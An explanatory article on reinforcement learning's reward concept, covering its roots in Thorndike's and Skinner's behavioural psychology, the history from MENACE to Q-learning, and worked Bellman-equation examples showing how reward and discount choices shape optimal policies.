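# Reward in reinforcement learning: its roots in behavioural psychology and the difficulty of specifying it

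## What is reinforcement learning, and what does "reward model" mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, using a single number, the reward, as the measure of how well it is doing. It helped to produce AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and developers now use it to train chatbots. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) define it as learning how to match situations to actions so as to get the most reward. In their view, it is distinctive because the learner has to discover good actions by trying them and because an action can affect rewards that arrive much later. The basic idea predates computers and comes from animal psychology, above all from Edward Thorndike's law of effect, the principle that responses followed by satisfaction become more likely in the same situation.

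The term "reinforcement learning" refers to a kind of problem, the methods for solving it and the field that studies both. Reward is part of the problem. An engineer can swap one learning algorithm for another and still be working on the same task, but changing the reward changes the task.

### The loop

The learner goes by the name of "agent", and everything outside it is the "environment". Time runs in steps. At step t the environment is in some state Sₜ and the agent picks an action Aₜ. One step later the agent receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and finds the environment in a new state Sₜ₊₁. Then the same thing happens again, which leaves a record like this:

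S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

States and actions can be almost anything. An action might be a voltage on the motor of a robot arm or, in one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a decision about whether to go to graduate school. The reward, however, is always a single number. The theory usually assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects what comes next. A task with this property is called a Markov decision process.

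Another example from the same book is an office robot that collects empty soda cans. It has only two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and when the battery is low it can also go home and recharge. Each can is worth a reward of 1. If the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3.

A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. The symbol π(a|s) stands for the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. One policy for the robot is "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low." Under another, the robot sometimes risks a search when the battery is low, with π(search|low) = 0.2 and π(recharge|low) = 0.8.

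The *reward function* is the rule that assigns the rewards. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes it as R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s. Where chance plays a part, R(s, a) is an average. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a successful search brings in two cans on average, and that one search in four on a low battery ends in a breakdown with no cans at all. Then

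R(low, search) = ¾ × 2 + ¼ × (−3) = 0.75,

while R(low, recharge) = 0, because the robot picks up nothing on the way home.

The boundary between the agent and the environment is less obvious. Sutton and Barto put a robot's motors and sensors in the environment because they count anything the agent cannot change at will as outside it. They also put the calculation of the reward outside the agent, even when it physically happens inside the machine, because it defines the task. The agent may still know exactly how its rewards are calculated, since the boundary marks the limit of its control, not its knowledge. Murphy is less strict. One of his diagrams shows the agent computing its own rewards by comparing its state with a goal, although in his formal definition of a Markov decision process the rewards come from the environment. The difference hardly matters for the mathematics, but Sutton and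 Barto place the reward calculation beyond the agent's control by definition, while whether a real system could interfere with that calculation depends on how it is engineered.

### Adding up rewards

Going by the next reward alone, a robot with a low battery should search, since 0.75 beats 0. That ignores what happens afterwards: a recharged robot can go back to searching without any risk of a breakdown. So the quantity the agent tries to make large is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over time, usually with less weight on the later ones:

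Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, and a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ⁻¹. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum, which works well for tasks that end, such as a game of chess. One run of such a task, from start to finish, is an *episode*.

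Discounting keeps the total reward finite. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has an infinite undiscounted sum, and infinite sums are no use for comparing policies. With discounting, the total is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. Discounting also favours speed. In an example of Murphy's, again with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after a delay of 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. He also suggests reading 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 suits an agent expected to last about two seconds.

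Rewards can depend on luck, so the agent aims at the return it can expect on average. The return expected from a state is that state's *value*, and a policy that makes the expected return as large as possible is an optimal policy. What counts as optimal depends on γ as well as on the reward function, and a very small task is enough to bring this out. Picture a corridor of seven cells:

| −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
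|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exit, worth 1 | | agent starts here | | | | exit, worth 2 |

At each step the agent moves one cell left or right. Entering an exit gives the reward shown there and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of 0. Walking straight to the left exit therefore gives the rewards 0, 1, and walking straight to the right exit gives 0, 0, 0, 2. Whether the larger reward is worth the longer walk depends on γ.

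### A score without a correction

Reinforcement learning differs from most machine learning in the feedback it uses. In supervised learning, the program learns from examples that come with the right answer. The training procedure compares the program's response with that answer and finds the direction of the error, such as whether an estimate was too high or too low. Sutton and Barto call this *instructive* feedback, and it gives the same right answer whatever the learner did. A reward is *evaluative* feedback, which depends entirely on the action the agent took. It measures how good that action was, but not whether another action would have been better.

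Barto illustrates the difference in a 2025 *Communications of the ACM* article, *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*. His example is a film-maker who wants high scores on a website that rates films by the percentage of professional reviews that are positive. The percentage doesn't show what the film should have been or what would have improved it, though the critics may have had opinions about both. The film-maker can only make another film and see whether the score goes up. Barto therefore thinks "trial and error" is misleading, since nobody computes an error in the supervised sense, and suggests "trial-and-evaluation" instead.

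A big advantage of learning from reward is that whoever supplies the reward does not need to know the right behaviour. Someone who plays chess badly can still see who won, so they can reward a program that plays far better than they do.

An agent that learns only from rewards has to explore. In the corridor, a teacher could label every cell with the correct move. Without those labels, the agent might go left, collect its 1, and have no way of knowing that there is a 2 at the other end. If it always repeats the best thing it has found so far, it may never find the 2.

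Sutton and Barto measured how much reward a learner can lose this way. They generated 2,000 random problems, each a repeated choice among ten actions with noisy rewards, and gave their learners 1,000 choices on each problem. A learner that always took the action with the best average so far found the best action in only about a third of the problems, and earned about 1 per choice when roughly 1.55 was possible. When it missed the best action, this was usually because its first tries of that action had happened to give low rewards, and it never tried it again. A learner that picked at random one time in ten did better in the long run and usually found the best action, but because it kept picking at random, it never chose that action more than 91% of the time.

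The agent can still reason and plan. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 Communications of the ACM interview with both men, Sutton objected to people who hear "trial and error" and conclude otherwise. He wants planning to count as part of reinforcement learning.

Whether or not the agent plans, the reward is the only standard for judging its behaviour, and somebody has to choose the rule that calculates the reward.

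### Three uses of "reward model"

People use "reward model" to mean that rule or one of two other things, and Murphy's overview contains all three meanings. From here on, "reward function" means the actual rule that assigns rewards in a task, "reward estimate" means an agent's own guess at that rule, and "learned reward model" means a network that developers train on human judgements.

By "reward models", Murphy means reward functions when he writes that in reinforcement learning the "transition and reward models" are typically unknown. The agent is not given advance information about how its actions will change the state or what rewards they will bring. The robot's reward function gives 1 per can and −3 per rescue, whether or not the robot has learned this.

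In reinforcement learning, a "model" of the environment is anything an agent can use to predict the results of an action. Sutton and Barto include two predictions, the next state and the next reward, so the agent builds its own estimate of reward. An agent with such a model can plan by trying out actions on the model before taking them in the world. Their Dyna-Q algorithm is a simple example. It keeps a table of what happened the last time the agent took each action in each state. Between real moves, it replays entries from the table and learns from them as if they had just happened. In a small maze with a reward of 1 at the goal, an agent without replay needed about 25 episodes to get close to the best route. With five replays per real move it needed about five episodes, and with fifty it needed three.

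A reward estimate can be wrong. If the soda-can robot has searched three times on a low battery, found two cans each time and never broken down, it will estimate the reward for that action as 2, although the true average is 0.75. Its plans will then be too risky until a few breakdowns lower the estimate.

The learned reward model is the newest of the three, and it is what most people writing about chatbots mean by "reward model". It is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of people's preferences. For the robot, people might watch pairs of video clips and pick the one in which it did better. Developers would then train a neural network to predict those choices and use its score as the reward, in place of the 1 per can and the −3 per rescue.

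Some uses of the term are looser than that definition. Murphy also applies "reward model" to MineCLIP, a network that researchers used to train agents in the video game Minecraft. It scores how well the last few frames of play match a goal written in plain English, such as shearing a sheep for wool. MineCLIP supplies rewards just as a learned reward model does, but it was trained on a large collection of videos paired with text, not on people's judgements of the agent's behaviour.

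Reward estimates and learned reward models are easy to confuse because both are learned and both predict something about reward, but their errors have different consequences. An agent with a bad reward estimate keeps receiving real rewards, which reveal the error. When developers train an agent on the output of a learned reward model, that output is the agent's reward. If the model gives a high score to something its developers would hate, the agent receives a high reward for it, and nothing in the training loop will correct the score unless people provide new judgements.

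## What did reinforcement learning take from behavioural psychology?

Psychologists developed the idea of learning from reward decades before there were computers to try it on. Reinforcement learning took its name, its central principle and some of its methods from them. Much of its mathematics came instead from research on controlling machines.

### Cats in boxes

Drawing on a 1938 account by the psychologist R. S. Woodworth, Sutton and Barto trace the idea of trial-and-error learning back to Alexander Bain, who wrote in the 1850s about learning by "groping and experiment". In 1894 the British psychologist Conway Lloyd Morgan used the term "trial and error" to describe what he had seen animals do. Edward Thorndike, an American, was perhaps the first to state it as a general principle, and he had measurements to go with it.

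In *Animal Intelligence*, which includes his experiments from the 1890s, Thorndike (1911) complained that earlier books discussed animals' intelligence but never their stupidity. They relied on anecdotes from people who wanted their pets to be clever. Everyone hears about a dog that finds its way home from Brooklyn to Yonkers, but nobody writes to a scientific magazine about the hundreds of dogs that get lost.

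Thorndike ran an experiment that other people could repeat. He shut a hungry cat in a box about 20 inches long, with food in sight outside. The cat could open the door with a simple act, such as pulling a loop of wire or turning a wooden button. Thorndike timed its escape and later put it back in. Most of the cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything for eight or ten minutes without stopping, and sooner or later a paw would catch the loop. Over many trials the useless movements dropped away, until the cat went for the loop as soon as it was in the box.

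Thorndike's cat 12 escaped 24 times from a box with a loop at the front. Its average times fell like this:

| Trials | Average escape time |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 64 seconds |
| 7 to 12 | 20 seconds |
| 13 to 18 | 10 seconds |
| 19 to 24 | 7 seconds |

The individual times were less smooth. The third escape took 90 seconds, three times as long as the second. Thorndike attributed such increases to chance, since the first few successes might all be accidents.

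Thorndike also thought the gradual fall in escape times showed that the cats weren't reasoning. George Romanes, an earlier writer on animal intelligence, had argued that cats which open latched doors must understand how doors work. Thorndike built a box with a thumb latch and tried eight cats in it. All eight pressed the latch down while struggling, five got out, and three eventually learned to attack the latch straight away. Two others escaped several times and then gave up, which makes little sense if they had worked out what the latch did. A cat that suddenly understood a complicated mechanism should show a sudden, lasting drop in its escape times, and Thorndike found no such case.

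This is a good answer to Romanes, because it shows that a cat can open a latch by accident and then learn to repeat it. It is weaker evidence that cats never reason. In one of the boxes, for instance, the string ran outside, where the cat couldn't see it, so the cat had little information to reason from.

The oddest box had no mechanism for the cat to work. Thorndike let the cat out whenever it licked itself, and the cats learned to do so because the reward strengthened the licking, even though it had no sensible connection to escape. The lick then shrank to little more than a quick turn of the head with a flick or two of the tongue, which was often still enough to earn the reward. Thorndike admitted that he didn't know why the lick shrank.

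The same book contains Thorndike's law of effect. Under this law, other things being equal, the connection between a situation and a response grows stronger when the response leads to satisfaction and weaker when it leads to discomfort. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. Thorndike later revised the law, partly because reward and punishment turned out to have different effects, and learning theorists have argued about it ever since.

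Sutton and Barto find two features of reinforcement learning in this law. The learner selects among alternatives by trying them and comparing the results, and it connects what it selects to a particular situation. Evolution, as people usually understand it, selects among alternatives but doesn't connect them to situations, while supervised learning makes connections without trying alternatives because its training examples already contain the answers. A reinforcement learning agent has to both select and connect, and the resulting connections are its policy.

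### Reinforcement and shaping

The word "reinforcement" came from the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov. The earliest use that Sutton and Barto know of in this sense is in a 1927 English translation of his book on conditioned reflexes. Pavlov meant the strengthening of a pattern of behaviour when an animal receives a stimulus, the reinforcer, at the right time relative to another stimulus or to a response. Some later psychologists extended the term to include weakening. Under either definition, the change in behaviour must outlast the reinforcer, so a noise that only startles an animal into running about is not a reinforcer.

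Psychologists also noticed that a stimulus that regularly comes with food can become reinforcing itself. They call it a *secondary reinforcer*, and it helps explain how animals learn when a reward is delayed. If a rat has to make ten turns before it eats, the food comes rather late to strengthen the first turn, but a landmark that the rat associates with food can strengthen that turn much sooner.

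Clark Hull, a leading learning theorist of the 1930s and 1940s, explained learning from delayed rewards in two ways. He proposed that each action leaves a trace in the animal that fades over 30 to 40 seconds, and that a reward can still strengthen the action while the trace lasts. For longer delays, he thought that secondary reinforcement passes backwards from the goal. Both ideas have close counterparts in current algorithms. The eligibility trace is a fading record of recent states and actions, and the temporal-difference method uses later predictions of reward to correct earlier ones.

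Thorndike had run separate trials, whereas B. F. Skinner left an animal in a chamber with a lever or key it could press freely. A fixed rule, called the reinforcement schedule, determined which presses produced food or water. Skinner called this *operant* conditioning to stress that the animal's action affects its environment.

Skinner's term "negative reinforcement" can mislead readers who come from machine learning. It means that an animal does something more often because doing so makes something unpleasant go away. A negative reward in reinforcement learning, such as the soda-can robot's −3 for a dead battery, is a penalty.

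Skinner's most practical contribution was *shaping*. He and his colleagues wanted to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. They waited a long time for a swipe to reward, but none came, so they began rewarding anything slightly like a swipe, perhaps at first only a glance at the ball, and then required closer and closer approximations. A few minutes later the pigeon was knocking the ball around the box like, in Skinner's words, "a champion squash player".

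Skinner and other trainers had used the technique before, but the pigeon convinced him of its importance. The same problem arises in software, where an agent whose early actions never earn a reward has nothing to learn from, however good the reward function is. Sutton and Barto recommend starting with an easier problem and making it harder as the agent improves. Engineers can also add rewards for partial progress, but this creates other problems.

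### The first learning machines

People built machines on these principles before digital computers existed. In 1933 Thomas Ross made one that found its way through a simple maze and stored the route in the settings of its switches.

Alan Turing described a "pleasure-pain system" in a 1948 report. When his machine had no instruction for a configuration, it would choose at random and record the choice tentatively. Pain would cancel all the tentative entries, and pleasure would make them all permanent. Turing did little more with the idea. In his *Communications of the ACM* article, Barto writes that a working version would have been much like a modern reinforcement learning system. That seems generous, because if Turing's entries were really permanent, the machine would be stuck with the first choices that happened to end in pleasure, even if there were much better ones. Thorndike's connections,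 by contrast, grow stronger or weaker by degrees.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, demonstrated a mechanical mouse called Theseus in 1952. It got through a maze by trial and error, although its memory was in relays under the maze floor, which recorded the directions that had worked. Marvin Minsky, later one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described a learning machine in his 1954 doctoral thesis. He had built it from parts he called SNARCs (Stochastic Neural-Analog Reinforcement Calculators), which were meant to resemble the adjustable connections between brain cells.

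In a 1961 paper, Minsky also named the main difficulty with all such machines, the *credit-assignment problem*. This is the problem of deciding how much credit each decision should get when a long series of them ends in success. A chess player who wins after forty moves has made some good moves and probably some bad ones, and you can't tell from the result which were which.

Arthur Samuel had already programmed a partial answer. His checkers program, described in 1959, used a formula to score board positions and improved the formula by playing against itself. It looked several moves ahead and adjusted the formula so that the score of the current position came closer to the scores of the positions it expected to reach. The program could therefore get some feedback on an early move long before the game ended.

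That is very like a secondary reinforcer, but Samuel doesn't seem to have got the idea from psychology. According to Sutton and Barto, he made no reference to animal learning, and his inspiration apparently came from Shannon's suggestion about programming a computer to play chess. Minsky pointed out the connection two years later. So a resemblance between an algorithm and a theory of animal learning doesn't prove that one came from the other.

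### One game against the matchboxes

Donald Michie built MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, from matchboxes and coloured beads, and it learned to play tic-tac-toe. MENACE clearly borrowed from psychology. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie (1963) wrote that his picture of trial-and-error learning used the concepts and terminology of experimental psychology. Gardner (1991), in *A Matchbox Game-Learning Machine*, recommended the design to readers who wanted to experiment with game-learning machines but didn't own a computer.

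MENACE always played first, with noughts. It had 287 boxes, one for each position it could face, with rotations and mirror images counting as the same position. Each colour of bead stood for a move. To choose its move, someone picked up the box for the current position, shook it and tilted it forward, and a V-shaped partition caught one bead. In reinforcement learning terms, the box is the state, the bead is the action, and the mixture of beads in all the boxes is the policy.

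At the start, each possible move had four beads in the box for the first turn, three in the boxes for the second, two for the third and one for the fourth. Here is a made-up game with those numbers:

1. The opening box holds 12 beads, four each for a corner, the middle of a side and the centre. The bead is gold, so MENACE takes the centre. The opponent takes the middle of the left side.
2. There are seven free squares, but because of symmetry only four moves are really different, with three beads for each. The bead is white, and MENACE takes the top left corner. The opponent has to block at the bottom right.
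3. Five squares are free, with two beads for each. MENACE takes the top right corner and now threatens to complete two different lines. The opponent can block only one of them, and does so at the bottom left.
4. Three squares are free, with one bead for each. The top middle wins the game. The bottom middle leads to a draw if the opponent replies correctly. The third bead, for the middle of the right side, lets the opponent win along the bottom row.

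After the game, Michie changed the contents of every box that MENACE had used. For a win, he added three beads of the colour it had drawn from that box. For a draw he added one, and for a loss he took the drawn bead away. This is how each result would change the chance of drawing the same colour next time:

| Turn | Before the game | After a win | After a draw | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
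| 1 | 4 in 12 (33%) | 7 in 15 (47%) | 5 in 13 (38%) | 3 in 11 (27%) |
| 2 | 3 in 12 (25%) | 6 in 15 (40%) | 4 in 13 (31%) | 2 in 11 (18%) |
| 3 | 2 in 10 (20%) | 5 in 13 (38%) | 3 in 11 (27%) | 1 in 9 (11%) |
| 4 | 1 in 3 (33%) | 4 in 6 (67%) | 2 in 4 (50%) | 0 in 2 (0%) |

Michie deliberately made the last box change the most, because common sense and observations of animals suggested that the most recent choice deserves the largest share of the credit or blame. This is still a crude solution to Minsky's problem. If MENACE draws the losing bead on the fourth turn, the method also punishes the three good moves before it, and only further games can correct this.

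Michie also had a computer version, which used a different formula for the reinforcements. In two trial runs, it played first against an opponent that moved at random, and it did not reach perfect play in either. Michie thought the reinforcements were almost certainly too strong, so the program formed early preferences from too little evidence and never entirely lost them. When both sides learned, they played at close to expert level after a few hundred games.

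He then changed the program so that it valued each result by comparing it with the average of past results. A draw now counted as a good result for a player that usually lost and a bad one for a player that usually won. Even in tic-tac-toe, deciding how much a draw should be worth took some thought.

### Why the line nearly died out

Interest in this sort of learning faded in the 1960s and 1970s. Barto, who reviewed the early literature with Sutton, writes in a 2019 *AI Magazine* article that the main reason was that many researchers thought they were studying trial-and-error learning when they were studying supervised learning.

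For example, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a neural network on a digital computer in 1954 and had it learn by trial and error. Towards the end of their paper, they said they hoped to get networks to classify patterns, which doesn't require trial and error, and their next paper was entirely about that. In 1960, Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff compared their learning method to a boss looking for a better worker by trial and error. But their method was given the correct output in advance and learned by reducing the gap between it and the network's output.

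The word "error" made this easy to miss, so Barto prefers "trial-and-evaluation". Another cause, he says, is that most AI researchers had turned from learning to symbolic programs and regarded trial and error as a weak, general-purpose method.

This history comes from the two people who did most to revive the subject, so it isn't neutral, but the papers that Barto quotes support it. There were also exceptions. Engineers began to use the term "reinforcement learning" in the 1960s. In 1968 Michie and R. A. Chambers described BOXES, a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart when its only feedback was a signal that it had failed. Widrow returned to the subject in 1973 with a method that he and his colleagues called "learning with a critic", which learned to play blackjack.

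### The hedonistic neuron

The revival began with A. Harry Klopf, a senior scientist at a US Air Force laboratory. Klopf thought that living things try to maximize something, whereas most biologists thought that they seek equilibrium, like a body that keeps its temperature steady. He proposed that each neuron is itself a hedonist that treats the signals exciting it as rewards and the signals inhibiting it as punishments. Its connections would then change according to a small-scale law of effect.

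Klopf also felt that machine learning researchers had turned to pattern recognition and neglected agents that want something. Sutton says in the *Communications of the ACM* interview that this disappointment led Klopf to get the Air Force to fund a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Barto joined in 1977 as a postdoctoral researcher, and Sutton followed as a graduate student. Sutton had a degree in psychology and had written to Klopf after coming across his work in the library at Stanford.

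Barto and Sutton's job was to find out whether Klopf was right, and they only had to deliver reports. They dropped parts of his theory but kept his distinction between reducing an error to zero and collecting as much reward as possible over time. They also took up his interest in animal experiments, and by 1981 they had published a model of Pavlovian conditioning.

In 1983 they and Charles Anderson, another student, returned to Michie and Chambers's pole-balancing problem. One part of their program chose the pushes by trial and error. The other learned to predict the penalty for dropping the pole, so the first part could get feedback before the pole fell. Using the predicted penalty as feedback was another form of secondary reinforcement.

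### What came from control theory

The mathematics came instead from work in the mid-1950s, when Richard Bellman and others were studying how to control a system, such as a machine, so that some measure of its behaviour over time is as large or as small as possible. Bellman gave every state a value, the best total that a controller could still achieve from there. The value of a state depends on the next reward and on the value of the state that follows, so the values can be calculated by starting at the end and working backwards. In the seven-cell corridor, the cell beside the right-hand exit is worth 2 and the cell before it is worth 2γ.

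Bellman called his method dynamic programming, and in 1957 he introduced the Markov decision process, a version that includes chance. The modern theory of return, value and optimal policy grew out of this work and owes very little to Thorndike.

Bellman's method does not involve learning. The usual calculation needs a complete description of the system before it starts, and it runs backwards in time, whereas an animal has to learn as time moves forwards. Sutton and Barto think these differences helped keep Bellman's method and the study of learning apart, as did the divide between their disciplines. Ian Witten combined the two in a 1977 paper, but Sutton and Barto didn't come across it until 1981.

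Chris Watkins finally joined them, and he tells the story on his home page. In 1987 he was working for Philips in England, and the company sent him to a machine learning workshop in California. Bored during one talk, he interrupted to ask whether the speaker had done any work on animal learning. The speaker answered that it had "all been done" and carried on. In the coffee break Sutton told Watkins he liked the question and gave him some papers, including the one about the pole.

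Watkins read that paper over and over on the flight home. He thought some theory must explain why the algorithm worked, and he found it in the company library, in a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. The book assumed that the whole decision process was known in advance. Watkins wondered whether a small animal living inside such a process could still learn the best policy if it didn't know the structure and could only explore one state at a time.

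Watkins's answer was an algorithm called Q-learning, which he presented in his thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, submitted in May 1989. The proof in the thesis had a gap, which he and Peter Dayan closed in 1992. Sutton and Barto date the full merger of the two traditions to the thesis.

### What the field left behind

The early machine builders borrowed from a largely behaviourist psychology. Behaviourists wanted to explain what animals do by what an observer can see, and they distrusted explanations based on inner states. Thorndike, who was less strict, wrote freely about pleasure and wanted to know what his cats felt. Skinner was much stricter, and objected even to the idea of a stored connection between a situation and a response. He preferred to talk about consequences selecting among the things an animal does spontaneously.

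A reinforcement learning program has to store what it has learned somewhere, whether as a policy, a table of values or a model of the world. In this respect it has more in common with the ideas of Edward Tolman than with the stimulus-and-response view he opposed. Tolman argued that rats learn a map of a maze even when there is no food in it, and use the map once they have a reason to. An agent that plans with a model of its environment does much the same.

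Sutton and Barto note that some people still use "reinforcement learning" to mean only the learning of responses directly from rewards and penalties, a definition they reject. It would have suited many behaviourists, but Sutton argues that planning and reasoning belong to the same subject as trial and error. The word "control" is also used differently in reinforcement learning, where the agent controls its environment, than in animal psychology, where it usually means that stimuli and reinforcement schedules control the animal.

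The two fields also get their rewards in different ways. Thorndike kept his cats in what he called "practically utter hunger" so that they would want the food. Evolution had already made food rewarding to them. Psychologists can also check whether something is a reinforcer by watching how the animal's behaviour changes. A program has no hunger, so its designer has to specify what counts as a reward.

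## How does a reward define the best behaviour, and how does an agent learn it?

A designer's choice of reward function, discount factor and environment determines the best policy. For a small task, you can work out this policy by hand. Finding it is much harder for an agent that doesn't know how its environment works and has to learn by trial and error.

### Values and the Bellman equation

The Markov decision process, the standard description of a task, has five parts:

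- the states that the environment can be in
- the actions that the agent can take
- the transition probabilities, where P(s′|s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
- the reward function R(s, a)
- the discount factor γ

The policy π is not on the list because the agent has to find it. Each policy has a *value function*, Vπ(s), which gives the expected return for an agent that starts in state s and follows π.

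The same state can have different values under different policies. In a golf example from Sutton and Barto, each stroke has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so the value of a position is minus the number of strokes still to play. A golfer who uses only the putter needs six strokes from the tee, so the tee is worth −6 under that policy. It is worth −3 under a policy that takes two drives and a putt.

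To calculate values, it helps that a return contains another return. The return from now on is the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

Taking averages on both sides gives the Bellman equation for a policy:

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) Vπ(s′) ]

The symbol Σ means "add up". The inner sum averages the values of the states that action a might lead to. The outer sum averages over the actions that the policy might pick. So the value of a state is the average next reward plus the discounted average value of the next state.

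An optimal agent wouldn't average over actions. It would take the best one, so the equation for the optimal values V∗ has a maximum in place of the outer sum:

V∗(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) V∗(s′) ]

This is the *Bellman optimality equation*, and there is one for every state. If there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies all the equations.

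The part inside the square brackets is called Q∗(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. An agent with a table of Q∗ can behave optimally without planning, by looking up the action with the highest value in its current state. An agent that has only V∗ must also know where each action leads in order to choose the best one.

In a finite Markov decision process, there is always at least one policy that does at least as well as every other from every state, even though some policies do better from some states and worse from others. At least one of these best policies involves no randomness. If several policies tie for best, they all have the same value in each state.

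The soda-can robot from earlier makes a good test. With a low battery, a search had an average reward of 0.75 and a trip home to recharge had a reward of 0. Leave out the option of waiting, and suppose that γ = 0.9, that a search on a high battery brings in two cans, and that half of those searches leave the battery low. A breakdown ends with a rescue and a full battery. The two equations are then:

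V∗(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [ ½V∗(high) + ½V∗(low) ]

V∗(low) = the larger of
- 0.75 + 0.9 × [ ¼V∗(high) + ¾V∗(low) ], for searching
- 0.9 × V∗(high), for recharging

The solution is V∗(high) ≈ 13.79 and V∗(low) ≈ 12.41, and the robot should recharge when its battery is low. One risky search followed by optimal behaviour would be worth about 12.23, slightly less than recharging. With γ = 0.5, searching is better, worth 1.86 compared with 1.64 for recharging.

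### The corridor, solved

In the seven-cell corridor, the two-step walk from cell 0 to the left exit has a return of γ × 1, and the four-step walk to the right exit has a return of γ³ × 2.

| | Left exit | Right exit |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.458 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two returns are equal when γ = 2γ³, so γ² = ½ and γ ≈ 0.707. The agent should go right when γ is higher than this and left when it is lower.

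The Bellman equation also gives the best move from every other cell. Here are the optimal values, with arrows for the best direction:

| Cell | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.31 → | 1.46 → | 1.62 → | 1.8 → | 2 → |
| γ = 0.5 | 1 ← | 0.5 ← | 0.5 → | 1 → | 2 → |

With γ = 0.9, even an agent standing right beside the left exit should turn round and walk five steps to the other one.

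Changing the environment can have the same effect as changing γ. Suppose each step has a one in four chance of dropping the agent through a trapdoor, which ends the episode with no reward. The rewards at the exits are the same and γ is still 0.9, but the longer walk is now riskier. Going left is worth about 0.51 and going right about 0.46, so the agent should go left. "Best" therefore means best for a particular reward function, discount factor and environment. If the reward function is foolish, the optimal policy may not be good or sensible in any other sense.

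A computer can find the values by a method called *value iteration*. It starts with a guess of 0 for every cell, then puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation to get better ones, and repeats. For the corridor with γ = 0.9, the guesses go like this:

| Sweep | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 1.8 | 2 |
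| 4 | 1 | 1.458 | 1.62 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.312 | 1.458 | 1.62 | 1.8 | 2 |

After two sweeps, going left from cell 0 seems best, because the larger reward doesn't affect that cell's value until the fourth sweep. After the fifth, the values stop changing. In general, each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less, so enough sweeps will bring the values as close as you like to the correct ones.

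Like any form of dynamic programming, this needs a full description of the task and enough computing time to go through every state. The rules of backgammon are fully known, but the game has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated in 2018 that the fastest computers of the day would need thousands of years to solve its Bellman equation.

### Which changes to the reward matter?

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the order of the policies. If the exits are worth 10 and 20 instead of 1 and 2, every return is ten times as large, so the best policy is still the best. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the order.

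Adding the same number to every reward can change the best behaviour in the corridor. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the designer adds −1 to the reward for every step, including the last. Walking left now gives the rewards −1, 0, and walking right gives −1, −1, −1, 1, so left has the higher discounted return. If the designer adds +1 instead, the agent can pace back and forth and collect a reward of 1 at each step for as long as it stays out of the exits.

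| Added to every reward | Left exit | Right exit | Pacing forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.9 | 1.458 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.0 | −1.98 | −10 |
| +1 | 2.8 | 4.90 | 10 |

With nothing added, the agent should go to the right exit. Adding −1 makes the nearest exit the best choice, and adding +1 makes it best never to leave. The right exit stays best only if the added number is between about −0.36 and 0.22.

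This happens because the agent's choices affect how long the episode lasts, and so how many times it collects the added reward. In a task that never ends, every policy collects it forever. Adding a constant c to each reward then raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ) under any policy, so the best policy stays the same.

In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, an agent keeps returning to a state where it has two choices. One gives a reward of 1 followed by 0, and the other gives 0 followed by 2. With γ = 0.9, always choosing the first is worth about 5.26 and always choosing the second about 9.47. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers both values by 10, to −4.74 and −0.53, so the second choice is still better.

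A penalty for each step can also be what a designer needs. In another of their exercises, a robot gets a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. It keeps wandering and shows no improvement. Every escape has a return of 1, however long it takes, so the robot has no incentive to escape quickly. A reward of −1 per step or a discount factor below 1 would give faster escapes a higher return.

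Two quite different reward functions can also produce the same best behaviour. For the pole on the moving cart, the designer can give a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up and end the episode when it falls. Or the designer can treat the task as endless, give −1 for each fall and 0 otherwise, and discount later rewards. In both versions, the agent does best by keeping the pole up for as long as possible.

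A reward function favours whichever policies earn the most total reward, so a designer can't judge it by the signs of its numbers or by how reasonable each one looks. Potential-based shaping adds rewards for progress in a way that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. A flat bonus per step lacks this guarantee in a task that can end.

### Learning without the transition probabilities

An agent that doesn't know P or R has to use experience to estimate what it needs. To do this, it must try enough different actions and work out which of them contributed to a reward that arrives later.

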